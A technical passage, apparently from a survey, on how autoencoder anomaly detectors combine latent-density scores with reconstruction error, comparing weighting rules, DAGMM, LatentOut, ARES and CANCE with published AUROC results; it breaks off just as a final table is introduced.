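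| Dataset | Latent only | Reconstruction only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.926 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.627 | 0.603 | 0.641 |
| UCSD Ped2, video of a pedestrian walkway | 0.933 | 0.909 | 0.954 |
| ShanghaiTech, surveillance video | 0.695 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| DR(eye)VE, maps of where drivers look | 0.917 | 0.863 | 0.926 |

The combined score beat the better of its two components by 0.009 to 0.026 on four of the five datasets. On ShanghaiTech, adding the latent term made no real difference.

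One minus the latent-only AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly has a more probable code than a random normal input. That chance is about 7% on MNIST, 31% on ShanghaiTech and 37% on CIFAR-10, so anomalies with high-density codes are a minority on digits but very common on photographs, at least under this density. A density that fits the codes badly would also raise these figures, and the quality of the fit does affect AUROC. On UCSD Ped2, a one-layer density network gave an AUROC of 0.849 and a five-layer one gave 0.954, a larger gain than came from adding reconstruction error to the latent score.

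Abati and colleagues suggest that compact training forces novel inputs into a high-probability region of the latent space, where they are reconstructed worse and so are easier to detect. If this happened to all anomalies, the latent-only score could do no better than chance. That score reached 0.926 on MNIST, which shows that few anomalies there are affected. The predicted benefit for reconstruction is also small. Reconstruction error from their network reached 0.949 on MNIST and 0.603 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.942 and 0.590 for a denoising autoencoder with the same architecture and no density network.

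Every version of the score does poorly on CIFAR-10. When Abati and colleagues gave the model features from a classifier trained with CIFAR-10's own labels instead of raw pixels, its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.99. Features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raised it only to 0.72. So on photographs, the choice of features matters far more than whether the detector adds the second score.

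### Sum, maximum and separate thresholds

Instead of adding the two scores, one can give each its own threshold and raise an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. This is equivalent to dividing each score by its threshold and raising an alarm when the larger ratio exceeds 1. The larger ratio is often more convenient because it is a single number, from which one can compute an AUROC.

The p-norm covers both rules. For non-negative scores s₁ and s₂ it is

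(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

which is the sum at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this family for images from a camera on a commuter train. They rescale a latent distance and a reconstruction error by a low and a high percentile of their values on normal validation data, then join them with p = 2 or with the maximum. They describe the maximum as a hard decision, in which one score has to be too high, and p = 2 as a softer one, in which two fairly high scores can also trigger an alarm.

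The minimum has the opposite effect. *Uncertainty-Driven Anomaly Detection for Psychotic Relapse Using Smartwatches* (2026), which combines a heart-rate score with a sleep score, describes the maximum as an OR rule and the minimum as an AND rule. An AND rule is unsuitable for an autoencoder's two scores because, like a product, it flags neither A nor B.

In *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for combining scores. They used five scores from pretrained image networks, rather than the two scores of an autoencoder, and tested them on photographs of products with physical defects or with missing or misplaced parts. They divided each score by its 99th percentile on held-out normal images. The average AUROC was 92.5% with p = 6, 90.6% with the plain sum and 89.0% with the maximum of the scores' ranks.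 They argue that a sum dilutes strong evidence from one score when the others are low, while a maximum overreacts to a single outlier. They tested different values of p on the same benchmark, so the lead of p = 6 may be slightly overstated, although nearby values did about as well.

The same study found that including uninformative scores worsened detection. On a second benchmark, which contains only physical defects, two of the five scores reached 99.1% and all five together reached 78.4%.

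Process engineers have their own version of the sum. Yue and Qin (2001), in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, merge T² and Q, the two statistics that plant operators used to watch on separate charts. Their index divides each statistic by its own control limit:

φ = Q/δ² + T²/τ²

where δ² is the limit for Q and τ² the limit for T². An index of 1 has no special meaning, because a normal sample can have both statistics at moderate values. The index therefore needs its own limit. The usual one approximates φ on normal data by a scaled chi-squared distribution, with the scale and the degrees of freedom chosen to match the mean and variance of φ.

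In the running example, the 5% limit for T² is 3.84 and the 5% limit for Q is 3.84 times the variance of the dropped coordinate. φ is therefore the likelihood score divided by 3.84, so both scores rank the points in the same order. They agree because the example has one kept and one dropped direction. When the kept and dropped parts differ in dimension, the choice of weights changes which anomalies the detector catches.

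### Setting the weights without anomalies

The earlier example has a 784-pixel image and a 16-number code, and the linear model holds exactly. One anomaly lies ten standard deviations out along a latent direction, and another lies equally far out along a dropped direction. Each adds 100 to the squared term for its direction. The table shows how far this moves the total, in standard deviations of the total on normal images.

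| Weights | Anomaly in the code | Anomaly in the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in the likelihood | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One over each term's standard deviation | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| One over each term's 5% control limit | 17.3 | 0.5 |

A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. With control-limit weights, the detector would miss most anomalies of the second kind, because the latent term's random variation hides them. Likelihood weights treat the two anomalies alike but would miss some of both. With separate thresholds, the anomalies lie 17.7 and 2.6 standard deviations from the mean on their own scales, and each threshold lies at about 2, so the detector would usually catch either one. The best weights depend on where the anomalies lie, so normal data isn't enough to choose them.

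What normal data can supply is a common scale. Designers have several ways to compute it:

- Standard deviations, as in the score of Denouden and colleagues, use every held-out input but grow quickly if the scores have a long tail.
- The minimum and maximum, which Abati and colleagues use, depend on the two most extreme reference examples.
- Percentiles and the median are less sensitive to odd examples. *AutoGraphAD* (2025), a detector for network traffic, applies robust scaling to its reconstruction errors and its KL term so that none dominates, then multiplies them by weights that the user picks. *SMKC* (2026), a detector for time series, robustly standardises a nearest-neighbour distance between codes and a reconstruction error and adds them with fixed weights.
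- A probability model sets the scale itself. *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) describes a VAE whose decoder outputs a variance as well as a mean for each variable. The score is the negative log probability of the observed values plus the KL term, with no further weights.

The standard deviation used to scale the reconstruction error should be computed on held-out data. An autoencoder usually reconstructs its training inputs better than new ones, so a standard deviation computed on training data tends to be too small and gives the reconstruction term too much weight.

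Another option is to convert each score to a p-value, the share of normal inputs that score at least as high. This works whatever the score's distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to combine a VAE's reconstruction error with a classical radar detector, adding the weighted logarithms of the two p-values. Because the p-values may be correlated, Rouzoumka and colleagues set the final threshold from the combined score's values on data without targets.

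The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of held-out normal inputs. With 99 inputs it is 0.01, which contributes 4.61 to the sum of −log p. For two independent scores with equal weights, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 4.74. An anomaly with a perfectly central code contributes nothing through its latent score, so the detector could not flag it however large its reconstruction error. A few hundred held-out inputs are enough for a 5% false-alarm rate, but a trigger that accepts one event in 80,000 would need far more.

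Many published weights are chosen using labelled anomalies. In *Global Structure in Learned Latent Representations of Confusion-Limited LISA Data* (2026), which concerns a planned gravitational-wave detector in space, a weighted sum of reconstruction error and latent distance improved the AUROC by 35% over reconstruction error alone. This is the result for the best pair of weights, so it is closer to an upper limit than to what a designer without labelled anomalies should expect. The smartwatch study also chose the weights that gave the best detection performance on validation data.

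### When the second score helps

Niimi (2026), in *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, compares tuned and untuned weights for combining two scores. One is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. The other is the energy of a deep Boltzmann machine, a separate network trained to give low energy to typical combinations of inputs and hidden units. This energy serves as the density term, though it is not a density over the autoencoder's codes. Niimi averaged the AUROC over 20 random seeds on bank-marketing records and on network traffic.

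| Score | Bank marketing | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 0.731 | 0.9933 |
| Boltzmann energy | 0.713 | 0.9949 |
| Weighted sum, weights tuned with labels | 0.743 | 0.9949 |
| Average of the two ranks | 0.745 | 0.9953 |

Averaging ranks needs no tuning and did at least as well as the tuned sum on both datasets. The tuned weight for the energy was 0.4 on the bank data and 0.6 on the traffic data, so equal weights were close to the best ones. The ranks came from the whole scored batch, including anomalies. A detector that scores inputs one at a time would have to rank them against held-out normal data instead. The batch also contained the records used for training, which may inflate the measured performance.

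Niimi also paired the autoencoder with seven other detectors, and every pairing did worse than the autoencoder alone. On the bank data, adding a VAE's score lowered the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.717, and adding an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a record from the rest, lowered it to 0.692. Averaging with a weaker score helps only if that score catches enough anomalies that the stronger one misses. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE* found latent distance and reconstruction error complementary for some network records but left combining them to future work.

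Reconstruction error can also be the weaker of the two scores. In *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) study faults in industrial plants such as water-treatment systems, and separate out the difficult ones that a simple check of each sensor's range can't detect. In many of these, every sensor reads within its normal range but the combination is improbable, and a flexible decoder reproduces it accurately. Two detectors based on reconstruction scored between 0.30 and 0.48 on the difficult faults. Their own detector, which relies mainly on latent density, reached 0.849 on those of one plant, but it also differs from the other two in ways besides how it scores inputs.

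Their remedy is to score inputs by a mixture density over the codes and add the reconstruction residual only if a test on held-out normal data shows that the reconstruction generalises. The test led them to include the residual for two of their three plants. Because it uses only normal data, the test can rule out a residual that is unreliable on such data, but it can't show whether the faults that eventually occur will reconstruct well.

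## Estimating one density over codes and reconstruction features

In a weighted sum, a given reconstruction error adds the same amount to the score whatever the input's code. The alternative is to append the error to the code and estimate a single density over the longer vector. In the running example, the joined vector could be the code x₁ followed by the length of the residual, which averages 0.08 on normal inputs. A has the most common code, but no normal input has a residual length near 5, so A's joined vector lies in an empty region. B's residual length of 0 is unremarkable, but its code of 30 puts its joined vector far from those of normal inputs.

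### What a joined density adds to a sum

Write e for the reconstruction error. By the product rule, the score is

−log p(z, e) = −log p(z) − log p(e | z)

The first term is the latent score, and the second measures how unusual the error is among normal inputs with that code. *Anomaly Detection via Autoencoder Composite Features and NCE* (Liao and Brockmeier, 2025) shows that the sum of a latent score and a squared error is a special case. If the errors of normal inputs follow one exponential distribution with mean m at every code, the second term is e/m plus a constant. A density estimated from data need not assume that the errors are exponential or that their distribution is the same at every code.

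Combining latent likelihood and reconstruction error with a fixed weight assumes, among other things, that the errors don't depend on the code, an assumption that *ARES* disputes. In an autoencoder trained on all ten MNIST digits, an error of 0.06 would be high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8. Unlike a fixed weight, a single density over codes and reconstruction features can account for this difference.

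The other half is the exponential shape, which makes zero the most probable error. Real errors usually cluster around some positive value. In the example of a 784-pixel image with a 16-number code, an image with no residual lies almost 20 standard deviations below the average squared residual. A joined density flags that image, whereas a sum ranks it as the most normal possible. Flagging such images helps catch anomalies that are too easy to reconstruct, such as Yamaç and colleagues' blurred photographs, but it causes false alarms when a normal input happens to reconstruct very well.

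Joining the features also has a drawback, because the error becomes one entry among many. In the same example, suppose the squared residual is the seventeenth entry. An anomaly ten standard deviations out along a latent direction raises −log p(z, e) by 50, about 17 times the score's standard deviation on normal images. An anomaly equally far out along a dropped direction raises it by only about 3, or 1.1 standard deviations. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would usually miss the second anomaly.

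### The Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model

Zong and colleagues built the best-known detector of this kind, the Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model (DAGMM). It scores an input x in five steps:

1. The encoder maps x to a code, and the decoder maps the code to a reconstruction x̂.
2. Two reconstruction features measure how well x̂ matches x: the relative Euclidean distance ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖ and the cosine similarity x·x̂/(‖x‖‖x̂‖). The joined vector z consists of the code and these two numbers.
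3. A second, smaller network takes z and outputs K probabilities, which say how strongly z belongs to each of K Gaussians.
4. These memberships, computed over many training inputs, determine the Gaussians. The weight φₖ is the average membership in Gaussian k, and the mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ are averages weighted by membership.
5. The anomaly score is the energy, which is the negative log density of z under the mixture:

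E(z) = −log Σₖ φₖ exp(−½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)) / √det(2πΣₖ)

The usual way to fit a Gaussian mixture, expectation–maximization, alternates between assigning memberships and recomputing the Gaussians. It would run after the autoencoder has finished training. Predicting the memberships with a network lets gradients flow from the energy back into the encoder, so all the parts can train together on one loss:

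average ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ · average E(z) + λ₂ · Σₖ Σⱼ 1/(Σₖ)ⱼⱼ

The first part is the ordinary reconstruction loss, and the second favours codes that have high density under the mixture. The second part alone would allow a trivial solution, because halving every entry of a d-number code multiplies its density by 2ᵈ, and the decoder can undo the halving without losing accuracy. The third part prevents this by penalising small variances, which also keeps a Gaussian from collapsing onto a few training vectors, where its density would grow without limit.

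Zong and colleagues tested DAGMM on KDDCUP, a collection of network connection records. Because attacks make up four fifths of the records, the researchers treated attacks as normal data and ordinary traffic as anomalies. For a second dataset, KDDCUP-Rev, they discarded most of the attacks to make them the rare class. They averaged results over 20 runs and set the threshold so that the share of records flagged matched the known share of anomalies, which would not be known in real use. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are anomalies) and recall (the share of anomalies flagged).

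| Detector | KDDCUP | KDDCUP-Rev |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.734 | 0.783 |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the joined vectors after training | 0.725 | 0.284 |
| DAGMM, trained jointly | 0.937 | 0.938 |

When the number of flagged records equals the number of anomalies, precision, recall and F1 are equal. DAGMM therefore caught about 94% of the anomalies on both datasets, and about 94% of its alarms were correct. Anomalies make up a fifth of each dataset, so flagging a random fifth would give an F1 of 0.2.

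The method in the middle row uses the same kind of joined vector as DAGMM. It did slightly worse than reconstruction error on KDDCUP and only a little better than chance on KDDCUP-Rev, so joined features don't help by themselves. Zong and colleagues attribute this to training the two stages separately, which gives them inconsistent goals and can discard information the density needs. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the separately fitted mixture happened to model those codes poorly.

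GMM-EN, a variant of DAGMM trained without the reconstruction loss, reached only 0.195 on KDDCUP, which is chance level. This is not a clean test of latent density without reconstruction, because without that loss nothing forces the encoder to preserve information about the input, and its codes are not those of an autoencoder. A clean test would train the full DAGMM and then leave the two reconstruction features out of the density.

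### How DAGMM fared in later tests

Later researchers have rerun DAGMM as a baseline for their own methods and obtained much weaker results. Liao and Brockmeier trained it with their own network architecture and four Gaussians, treating one class at a time as normal. Its average AUROC was 0.531 on MNIST and 0.477 on CIFAR-10, about what guessing would give. On CIFAR-10 the covariance matrices degenerated, so Liao and Brockmeier cut the code from 64 numbers to 16. They report that training is unstable unless the code size and the number of Gaussians are set properly, and they conclude that DAGMM was not designed for images.

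Goodge, Hooi and colleagues got 0.896 on the same MNIST task in *ARES*. Both teams used public code, so the gap between 0.531 and 0.896 shows how much the result depends on settings that neither paper tuned for DAGMM. Even 0.896 is below the 0.970 from a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error. Across seven datasets with one normal class, DAGMM beat reconstruction error on two, both machinery sensor data. With several normal classes, it lost on all four datasets.

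Liao and Brockmeier also collect published F1 scores on three small tabular datasets. DAGMM scored 0.20 on abalone shells, 0.49 on thyroid tests and 0.49 on heart arrhythmia. Deep SVDD, which has no decoder and trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point, scored 0.62, 0.73 and 0.54 on the same datasets.

All these comparisons come from researchers proposing a competing method, who have less reason to tune DAGMM carefully. Even so, the comparisons suggest that the 0.937 on KDDCUP is specific to one kind of data. The KDDCUP code was a single number, so reconstruction features made up two of the three entries in the joined vector, and a mixture of Gaussians is easy to fit in three dimensions. With a 64-number code, each covariance matrix has more than 2,000 separate entries to estimate.

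### Distances to neighbours in the joined space

*LatentOut* (Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina, 2022) uses nearest-neighbour distances instead of fitting a Gaussian mixture or training a second network. It takes a trained autoencoder, appends each input's reconstruction error to its code, and rescales every entry to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input's score is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in this space.

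In their setting, unlike the usual one, the detector has to find anomalies in the same data it trained on. Each MNIST test contains about 6,000 images of one digit and 90 anomalies, ten from each of the other digits. The autoencoder therefore learns to reconstruct the anomalies too, which makes its reconstruction error less useful. In one test with zeros as the normal digit, a VAE with a two-dimensional code scattered the anomalies over the whole latent space, including the centre, and most of them had fairly low errors. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.906, and distance in the joined space had 0.991.

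The table gives the average AUROC over the ten classes of each dataset, with a 32-number code.

| Data | Autoencoder error | VAE error | VAE, joined space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.748 | 0.835 | 0.961 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.822 | 0.628 | 0.903 |

The joined score beat the reconstruction error of the same VAE on all twenty classes. The improvement is clearest for shirts, where reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.321, so anomalies usually reconstructed better than shirts, and the joined score reached 0.842. A density over errors can assign low density to an unusually low error, which would explain part of this improvement. The codes could also explain all of it, since Angiulli and colleagues don't rule this out by reporting the same neighbour distance on the codes alone. These tables show that the latent space holds useful information, but not that joining it to the error beats using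 it separately.

A high AUROC can also overstate how well a score works in practice. With the digit 8 as normal and ten anomalies from each other digit, only 28% of the 90 highest-scoring images were anomalies, compared with 11% for reconstruction error. Normal images outnumbered anomalies by more than sixty to one, so even a small share of misranked normal images fills the top of the list.

The number of neighbours k matters because the data contain the anomalies. If a group of similar anomalies has more than k members, they will be one another's nearest neighbours and look normal. Angiulli and colleagues recommend setting k to about a third of the expected number of anomalies, and find that a wide range of values works.

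The experiments on tabular data used a plain autoencoder. The joined score beat the autoencoder's reconstruction error on four of five small benchmark datasets and on all twelve classes of a smartphone dataset of human movements. But on seven of those twelve classes, either nearest-neighbour distance or an isolation forest, both simple detectors that work on the raw measurements, did better than the joined score.

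### Judging an error against its neighbours

The same paper proposes a second score that uses the code only to choose which inputs to compare against. It finds the k inputs with the nearest codes, computes the mean and standard deviation of their reconstruction errors, and expresses the input's own error in standard deviations from that mean. This approximates p(e | z) and leaves out p(z).

Without p(z), the score can again miss anomalies that have unusual codes but low reconstruction error. A has the same code as many normal points, and its error is far larger than theirs, so the score flags it. The nearest codes to B belong to the most extreme normal points, whose errors are small but not zero. B's error is 0, so its score is slightly negative and it isn't flagged. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the neighbour-relative score did worse than distance in the joined space on every class, even though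 Angiulli and colleagues used labels to pick the best code size and k for each score.

On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed. They used GANomaly, which re-encodes an autoencoder's reconstruction with a second encoder and flags inputs whose two codes differ. GANomaly's own score averaged 0.696 over the ten classes, distance in the joined space averaged 0.859, and the neighbour-relative score averaged 0.990. That last figure would be one of the best results reported for photographs without pretrained features. Abati and colleagues needed a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's labels to reach 0.99. The neighbour-relative score was also very high in the first training epochs, before the network could have learned much about the photographs. An unnoticed difference in how the normal images and anomalies entered the test could produce this pattern, so the figure needs independent replication before anyone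 relies on it.

Goodge and colleagues keep both factors. Their score for an input x is

s(x) = [‖x − x̂‖² − median of the neighbours' squared errors] + 0.5 · LOF(z)

The neighbours are the ten training inputs with the nearest codes. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of codes around the neighbours with the density around z. It is close to 1 inside a cluster, however dense or sparse the cluster is, and larger outside it. The bracketed term is close to zero for B, so detecting B depends on the LOF term.

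The bracket corrects for the typical size of the neighbours' errors but not for their spread. Suppose errors in one region are around 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and errors in another are around 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.002. An error 0.02 above the median is one standard deviation out in the first region and ten in the second, but the bracket has the same value in both. Goodge and colleagues observe that errors vary more where they are larger, so dividing by the spread, as the neighbour-relative score does, might improve their score.

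The table compares their score with reconstruction error from the same kind of autoencoder and with their rerun of DAGMM. The networks trained only on normal data.

| Data | Normal classes | Reconstruction error | DAGMM | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one | 0.970 | 0.896 | 0.979 |
| Fashion-MNIST | one | 0.923 | 0.880 | 0.916 |
| Motor current signals | one | 0.983 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| Online shop products | one | 0.853 | 0.680 | 0.879 |
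| Milling defects, first set | one | 0.712 | 0.822 | 0.895 |
| Milling defects, second set | one | 0.908 | 0.755 | 0.939 |
| Storage system failures | one | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.684 |
| MNIST | nine | 0.800 | 0.542 | 0.933 |
| Fashion-MNIST | nine | 0.710 | 0.576 | 0.725 |
| Motor current signals | all but one | 0.573 | 0.548 | 0.698 |
| Online shop products | all but one | 0.596 | 0.590 | 0.635 |

ARES beat reconstruction error in ten of the eleven rows. Its gain on MNIST grew from 0.009 with one normal digit to 0.133 with nine, as one would expect if the method is meant to allow for differences between kinds of normal input. The latent term was stronger than the error term when there were many normal classes, but weaker when there was only one.

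The choice of density estimate matters at least as much as the decision to include one. When Goodge and colleagues replaced LOF with the distance to a Gaussian, the AUROC on MNIST with one normal digit fell from 0.979 to 0.873, well below that of reconstruction error alone. A normalizing flow gave 0.973. They used a weight of 0.5 throughout, although the density scores have different scales, so the weight may explain part of the drop.

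The method is very sensitive to contaminated training data. With nine normal digits, making 0.5% of the training set anomalous reduced the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.684. Anomalies in the training set have large errors and unusual codes, so they become neighbours of other anomalies and make them look ordinary. Using 500 neighbours instead of ten raised the AUROC to 0.814 with the contaminated training set, but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.897 with clean data.

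### Learning the density by contrast with noise

Liao and Brockmeier use a neural network to learn the joined density without assuming a particular shape for it. Their joined vector contains the code, the squared error per pixel, and the cosine dissimilarity between the input and its reconstruction, defined as (1 − cosine similarity)/2.

The method is noise-contrastive estimation, which turns density estimation into classification. One draws artificial vectors from a known distribution pₙ, here a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the joined vectors, and trains a network to tell them from the real ones. With eight artificial vectors for every real one, the odds that a vector u is real are p(u)/(8pₙ(u)). If T(u) is the network's estimate of the log odds, then

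log p(u) = T(u) + log pₙ(u) + log 8

The anomaly score is the negative of this. For example, if the network outputs odds of one to eight, the real density at u equals the Gaussian density there.

The classifier learns most when the noise resembles the data, so training also adjusts the Gaussian to make the task harder, although its variances can only increase. Far from the normal data, there are few examples of either data or noise, so T(u) is an extrapolation. The Gaussian term keeps falling with distance, which gives the score some protection against errors in T(u), as long as T(u) doesn't rise faster than the Gaussian term falls.

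Autoencoder training also penalizes correlations between the entries of the code. This keeps the covariance matrix from becoming singular, a problem that arose with DAGMM. The encoder stops training before the decoder does, so that the penalty harms the reconstructions less.

A density fitted to normal data would flag unusually low reconstruction errors as anomalous, which Liao and Brockmeier consider a mistake. They therefore finally add as many artificial normal examples as there are real ones. Each keeps a real code but has reconstruction features drawn at random from below their most common value, so the network learns to treat low errors as normal. They call the complete method CANCE.

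Their ablation is the best-controlled test of joined features available, because they used the same networks and estimator for every density. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Data | Reconstruction error | Density of codes | Joined density | Joined density with low errors added (CANCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.951 | 0.841 | 0.970 | 0.977 |
| MNIST against corrupted MNIST | 0.897 | 0.784 | 0.913 | 0.922 |
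| CIFAR-10 | 0.541 | 0.651 | 0.653 | 0.654 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 features | 0.945 | 0.770 | 0.920 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 features | 0.878 | 0.776 | 0.829 | 0.880 |

On MNIST, the joined density does better than either reconstruction error or the density of codes alone, and the gain is largest where both are weak. With 8 as the normal digit, reconstruction error scored 0.858, the density of codes 0.806 and the joined density 0.946. Joining should work in this setting, where the code has six numbers and there are two reconstruction features.

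On CIFAR-10 the code has 64 numbers, and the joined density performs almost the same as the density of codes. This is good for most classes, where reconstruction error performs poorly. With birds as the normal class, however, reconstruction error scored 0.650, the density of codes 0.595 and the joined density 0.599, so the joined density gained little from the better of its two sources. The dilution calculated for the 16-number code would produce this result.

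The last two rows apply the method to features from ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, with principal component analysis in place of the autoencoder. The plain joined density did worse than reconstruction error alone on both datasets. Adding the artificial low errors raised the scores above reconstruction error, but only by 0.005 and 0.002. On these features, most of CANCE's performance comes from the principal component residual, which needs no density estimate. The task also remains hard when normal data are varied. CANCE scored 0.655 on the same kind of features with nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and one as anomalous.

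The joined density performs only slightly better than a sum on images. CANCE scored 0.977 on MNIST and 0.654 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.975 and 0.641 for the sum that Abati and colleagues used with a different network. Its results on tabular data are mixed. CANCE had an F1 of 0.83 on the abalone data, where the best of five other detectors had 0.68, but 0.59 on the arrhythmia data, where the best had 0.67. Liao and Brockmeier attribute the arrhythmia result to the dataset having many variables but too few records for the autoencoder to learn useful features.

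### Available code

Public research code exists for DAGMM, LatentOut and ARES. LatentOut and ARES work on an already trained autoencoder, so anyone with a working reconstruction detector can try them without retraining it. Both must store the code and error of every training input and search them for neighbours. In the MNIST tests of Goodge and colleagues, scoring took 1.2% of the total time, including training, with one normal digit and 3.5% with nine. That is fast enough for offline analysis, but the search would be too slow for a trigger like the one at CMS.

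## Anomalies that a combined score still misses

An input x passes a pair of thresholds if its residual has length at most ε and its code lies in a region K of high latent density. Because x is the sum of its reconstruction and its residual, it then lies within ε of D(K), the set of decoder outputs for codes in K. A threshold on a weighted sum of squared terms gives the same kind of guarantee, because neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed the threshold if the sum doesn't.

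With a sum, however, K can be very large. For the 784-pixel images with a 16-number code and likelihood weights, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about 849. An image with no residual passes if its squared latent distance is below 849, so K is a ball of radius 29, although normal codes lie about 4 from the centre. Separate thresholds that each let 97.5% of normal images pass shrink the radius to 5.4.

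An anomaly that passes must lie close to D(K). This can happen because the density model wrongly includes codes in K that no normal input has, because the decoder turns ordinary codes into outputs that aren't normal data, or because the anomaly differs from normal data by too little to exceed the threshold ε.

### Gaps, blur and small defects

A single Gaussian fitted to codes that form two groups has its peak between them. In Li and colleagues' example of two round clusters, the codes lie around 4.24 and −4.24 along the diagonal, and the fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 19. The point (0, 0), midway between the clusters, has a squared latent distance of 0, against 0.95 for the centre of either cluster, and the decoder reproduces it exactly, so both parts of the combined score take their most normal value there. With a mixture of two Gaussians, the density at 0 falls to about 1/4,000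 of its value at a cluster's centre, so this miss is easy to fix once someone notices the two groups.

An accurate latent density doesn't help when the decoder's outputs are abnormal. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* that VAEs tend to produce blurry reconstructions even of normal images. If a blurred photograph gets roughly the same code as the sharp original, its code is ordinary and its residual is smaller than the original's. The blurred photographs of Yamaç and colleagues had much lower errors than the sharp ones, so a combined score could have detected them only if their codes were unusual. There is a similar risk at the border between two normal classes. Bouman and Heskes decoded a mixture of a 0 and a 1 from such a border.

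A small defect barely changes the total error of a large image. Suppose a 256 × 256 image reconstructs perfectly except for camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per pixel. Its total squared error averages 26.2 with a standard deviation of 0.145. A scratch that changes 20 pixels by 0.1 each adds 0.2, or 1.4 standard deviations, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss it more often than not. The same scratch adds 79 standard deviations to the error of a 20-pixel window that covers it, so scoring windows separately and taking the largest score would find it easily. This method suits handwritten digits less well, because a 9 differs from a 4 or a 7 by a stroke whose shape is ordinary. In the experiment of Yamaç and colleagues, 87% of the 9s passed both tests.

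### How a central code hides a large residual

The latent codes of normal inputs rarely lie where their density is highest. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain this with the typical set, which contains the points whose −log p(z) is within a small tolerance of its average, the entropy. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, these points have a squared length close to d. When d is large, they form a thin shell of radius about √d that holds nearly all the probability but excludes the mean, where the density is highest.

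A sum of latent distance and reconstruction error rewards a code for lying inside this shell. With 16 Gaussian code dimensions, normal codes lie 3.94 from the mean on average, with a standard deviation of 0.70. An anomaly encoded exactly at the mean has a distance of 0, which is 5.6 standard deviations below average. If the score divides each term by its standard deviation, as that of Denouden and colleagues does, the anomaly's residual must be 5.6 standard deviations above average just to draw level with a typical normal input. To trigger a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, the residual must be about 7.9 standard deviations above average, assuming the two terms are independent and roughly Gaussian. Reconstruction error alone would need 1.6. The problem grows with the size of the code:

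| Code size | Average distance of normal codes | Standard deviation | Deficit of a code at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 3.94 | 0.70 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 7.97 | 0.71 | 11.3 |
| 256 | 15.98 | 0.71 | 22.6 |

This may explain part of the losses that Denouden and colleagues' score suffered with codes of 256 numbers or more. Other weights reduce the effect. Squaring the distance cuts the 16-dimensional deficit to 2.8, and the likelihood weights for a 784-pixel image cut it to 0.4 standard deviations of the total. But with those weights, a small residual can offset the penalty for a distant code within the ball of radius 29.

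Some anomalous inputs have both a central code and a small reconstruction error. Principal component analysis gives the average of all its training images a code of exactly 0 and reconstructs it perfectly. For handwritten digits, this average is a blurry grey shape. It has the highest possible density under the linear model, and every weighted sum of latent likelihood and reconstruction error ranks it as more normal than any real digit.

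### Two-sided tests and separate thresholds

Separate thresholds on latent distance and reconstruction error prevent a low value of one from offsetting a high value of the other. If each threshold accepts 97.5% of normal inputs, an anomaly at the latent mean is detected when its residual is only about 2 standard deviations above average, instead of the 7.9 needed with a combined score. An anomaly at the mean with an ordinary residual still passes, because the usual threshold on latent distance rejects only codes far from the mean.

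A two-sided test also rejects codes that are too close to the mean. It scores the distance from the shell, |M − 3.94| in the 16-dimensional example, so a code at the mean is 5.6 standard deviations out instead of the most normal code possible. For a VAE, the centre of this test should be the measured average distance of held-out normal codes, not √d, because the prior describes the encoder's mean plus its random noise, and the mean alone usually has a smaller norm.

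The length of a code contains no information about its direction. Osada and colleagues give the example of the five-dimensional code (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has a typical length although its first entry is 2.2 standard deviations from zero. Under an exact Gaussian, every direction is equally likely, so this code is no stranger than any other of that length. Direction matters when real codes are spread unevenly across directions, as their experiment on adversarial images confirms. They took photographs altered slightly to make a classifier fail and split each image's 3,072-number code into two parts. Both parts had abnormal lengths, but the deviations cancelled in the total length.

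They use a normalizing flow, whose code has as many dimensions as the input. In exact arithmetic a flow reconstructs every input perfectly, but rounding errors grow where the function changes steeply, and they expect it to do so off the surface of normal data. They use the resulting reconstruction error as a score. Their penalised version shifts the code along its own direction before decoding it, by an amount that grows with the square of the code's distance from the shell, so a code of atypical length adds to the reconstruction error. The table gives AUROCs, where CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits and TinyImageNet a set of small photographs.

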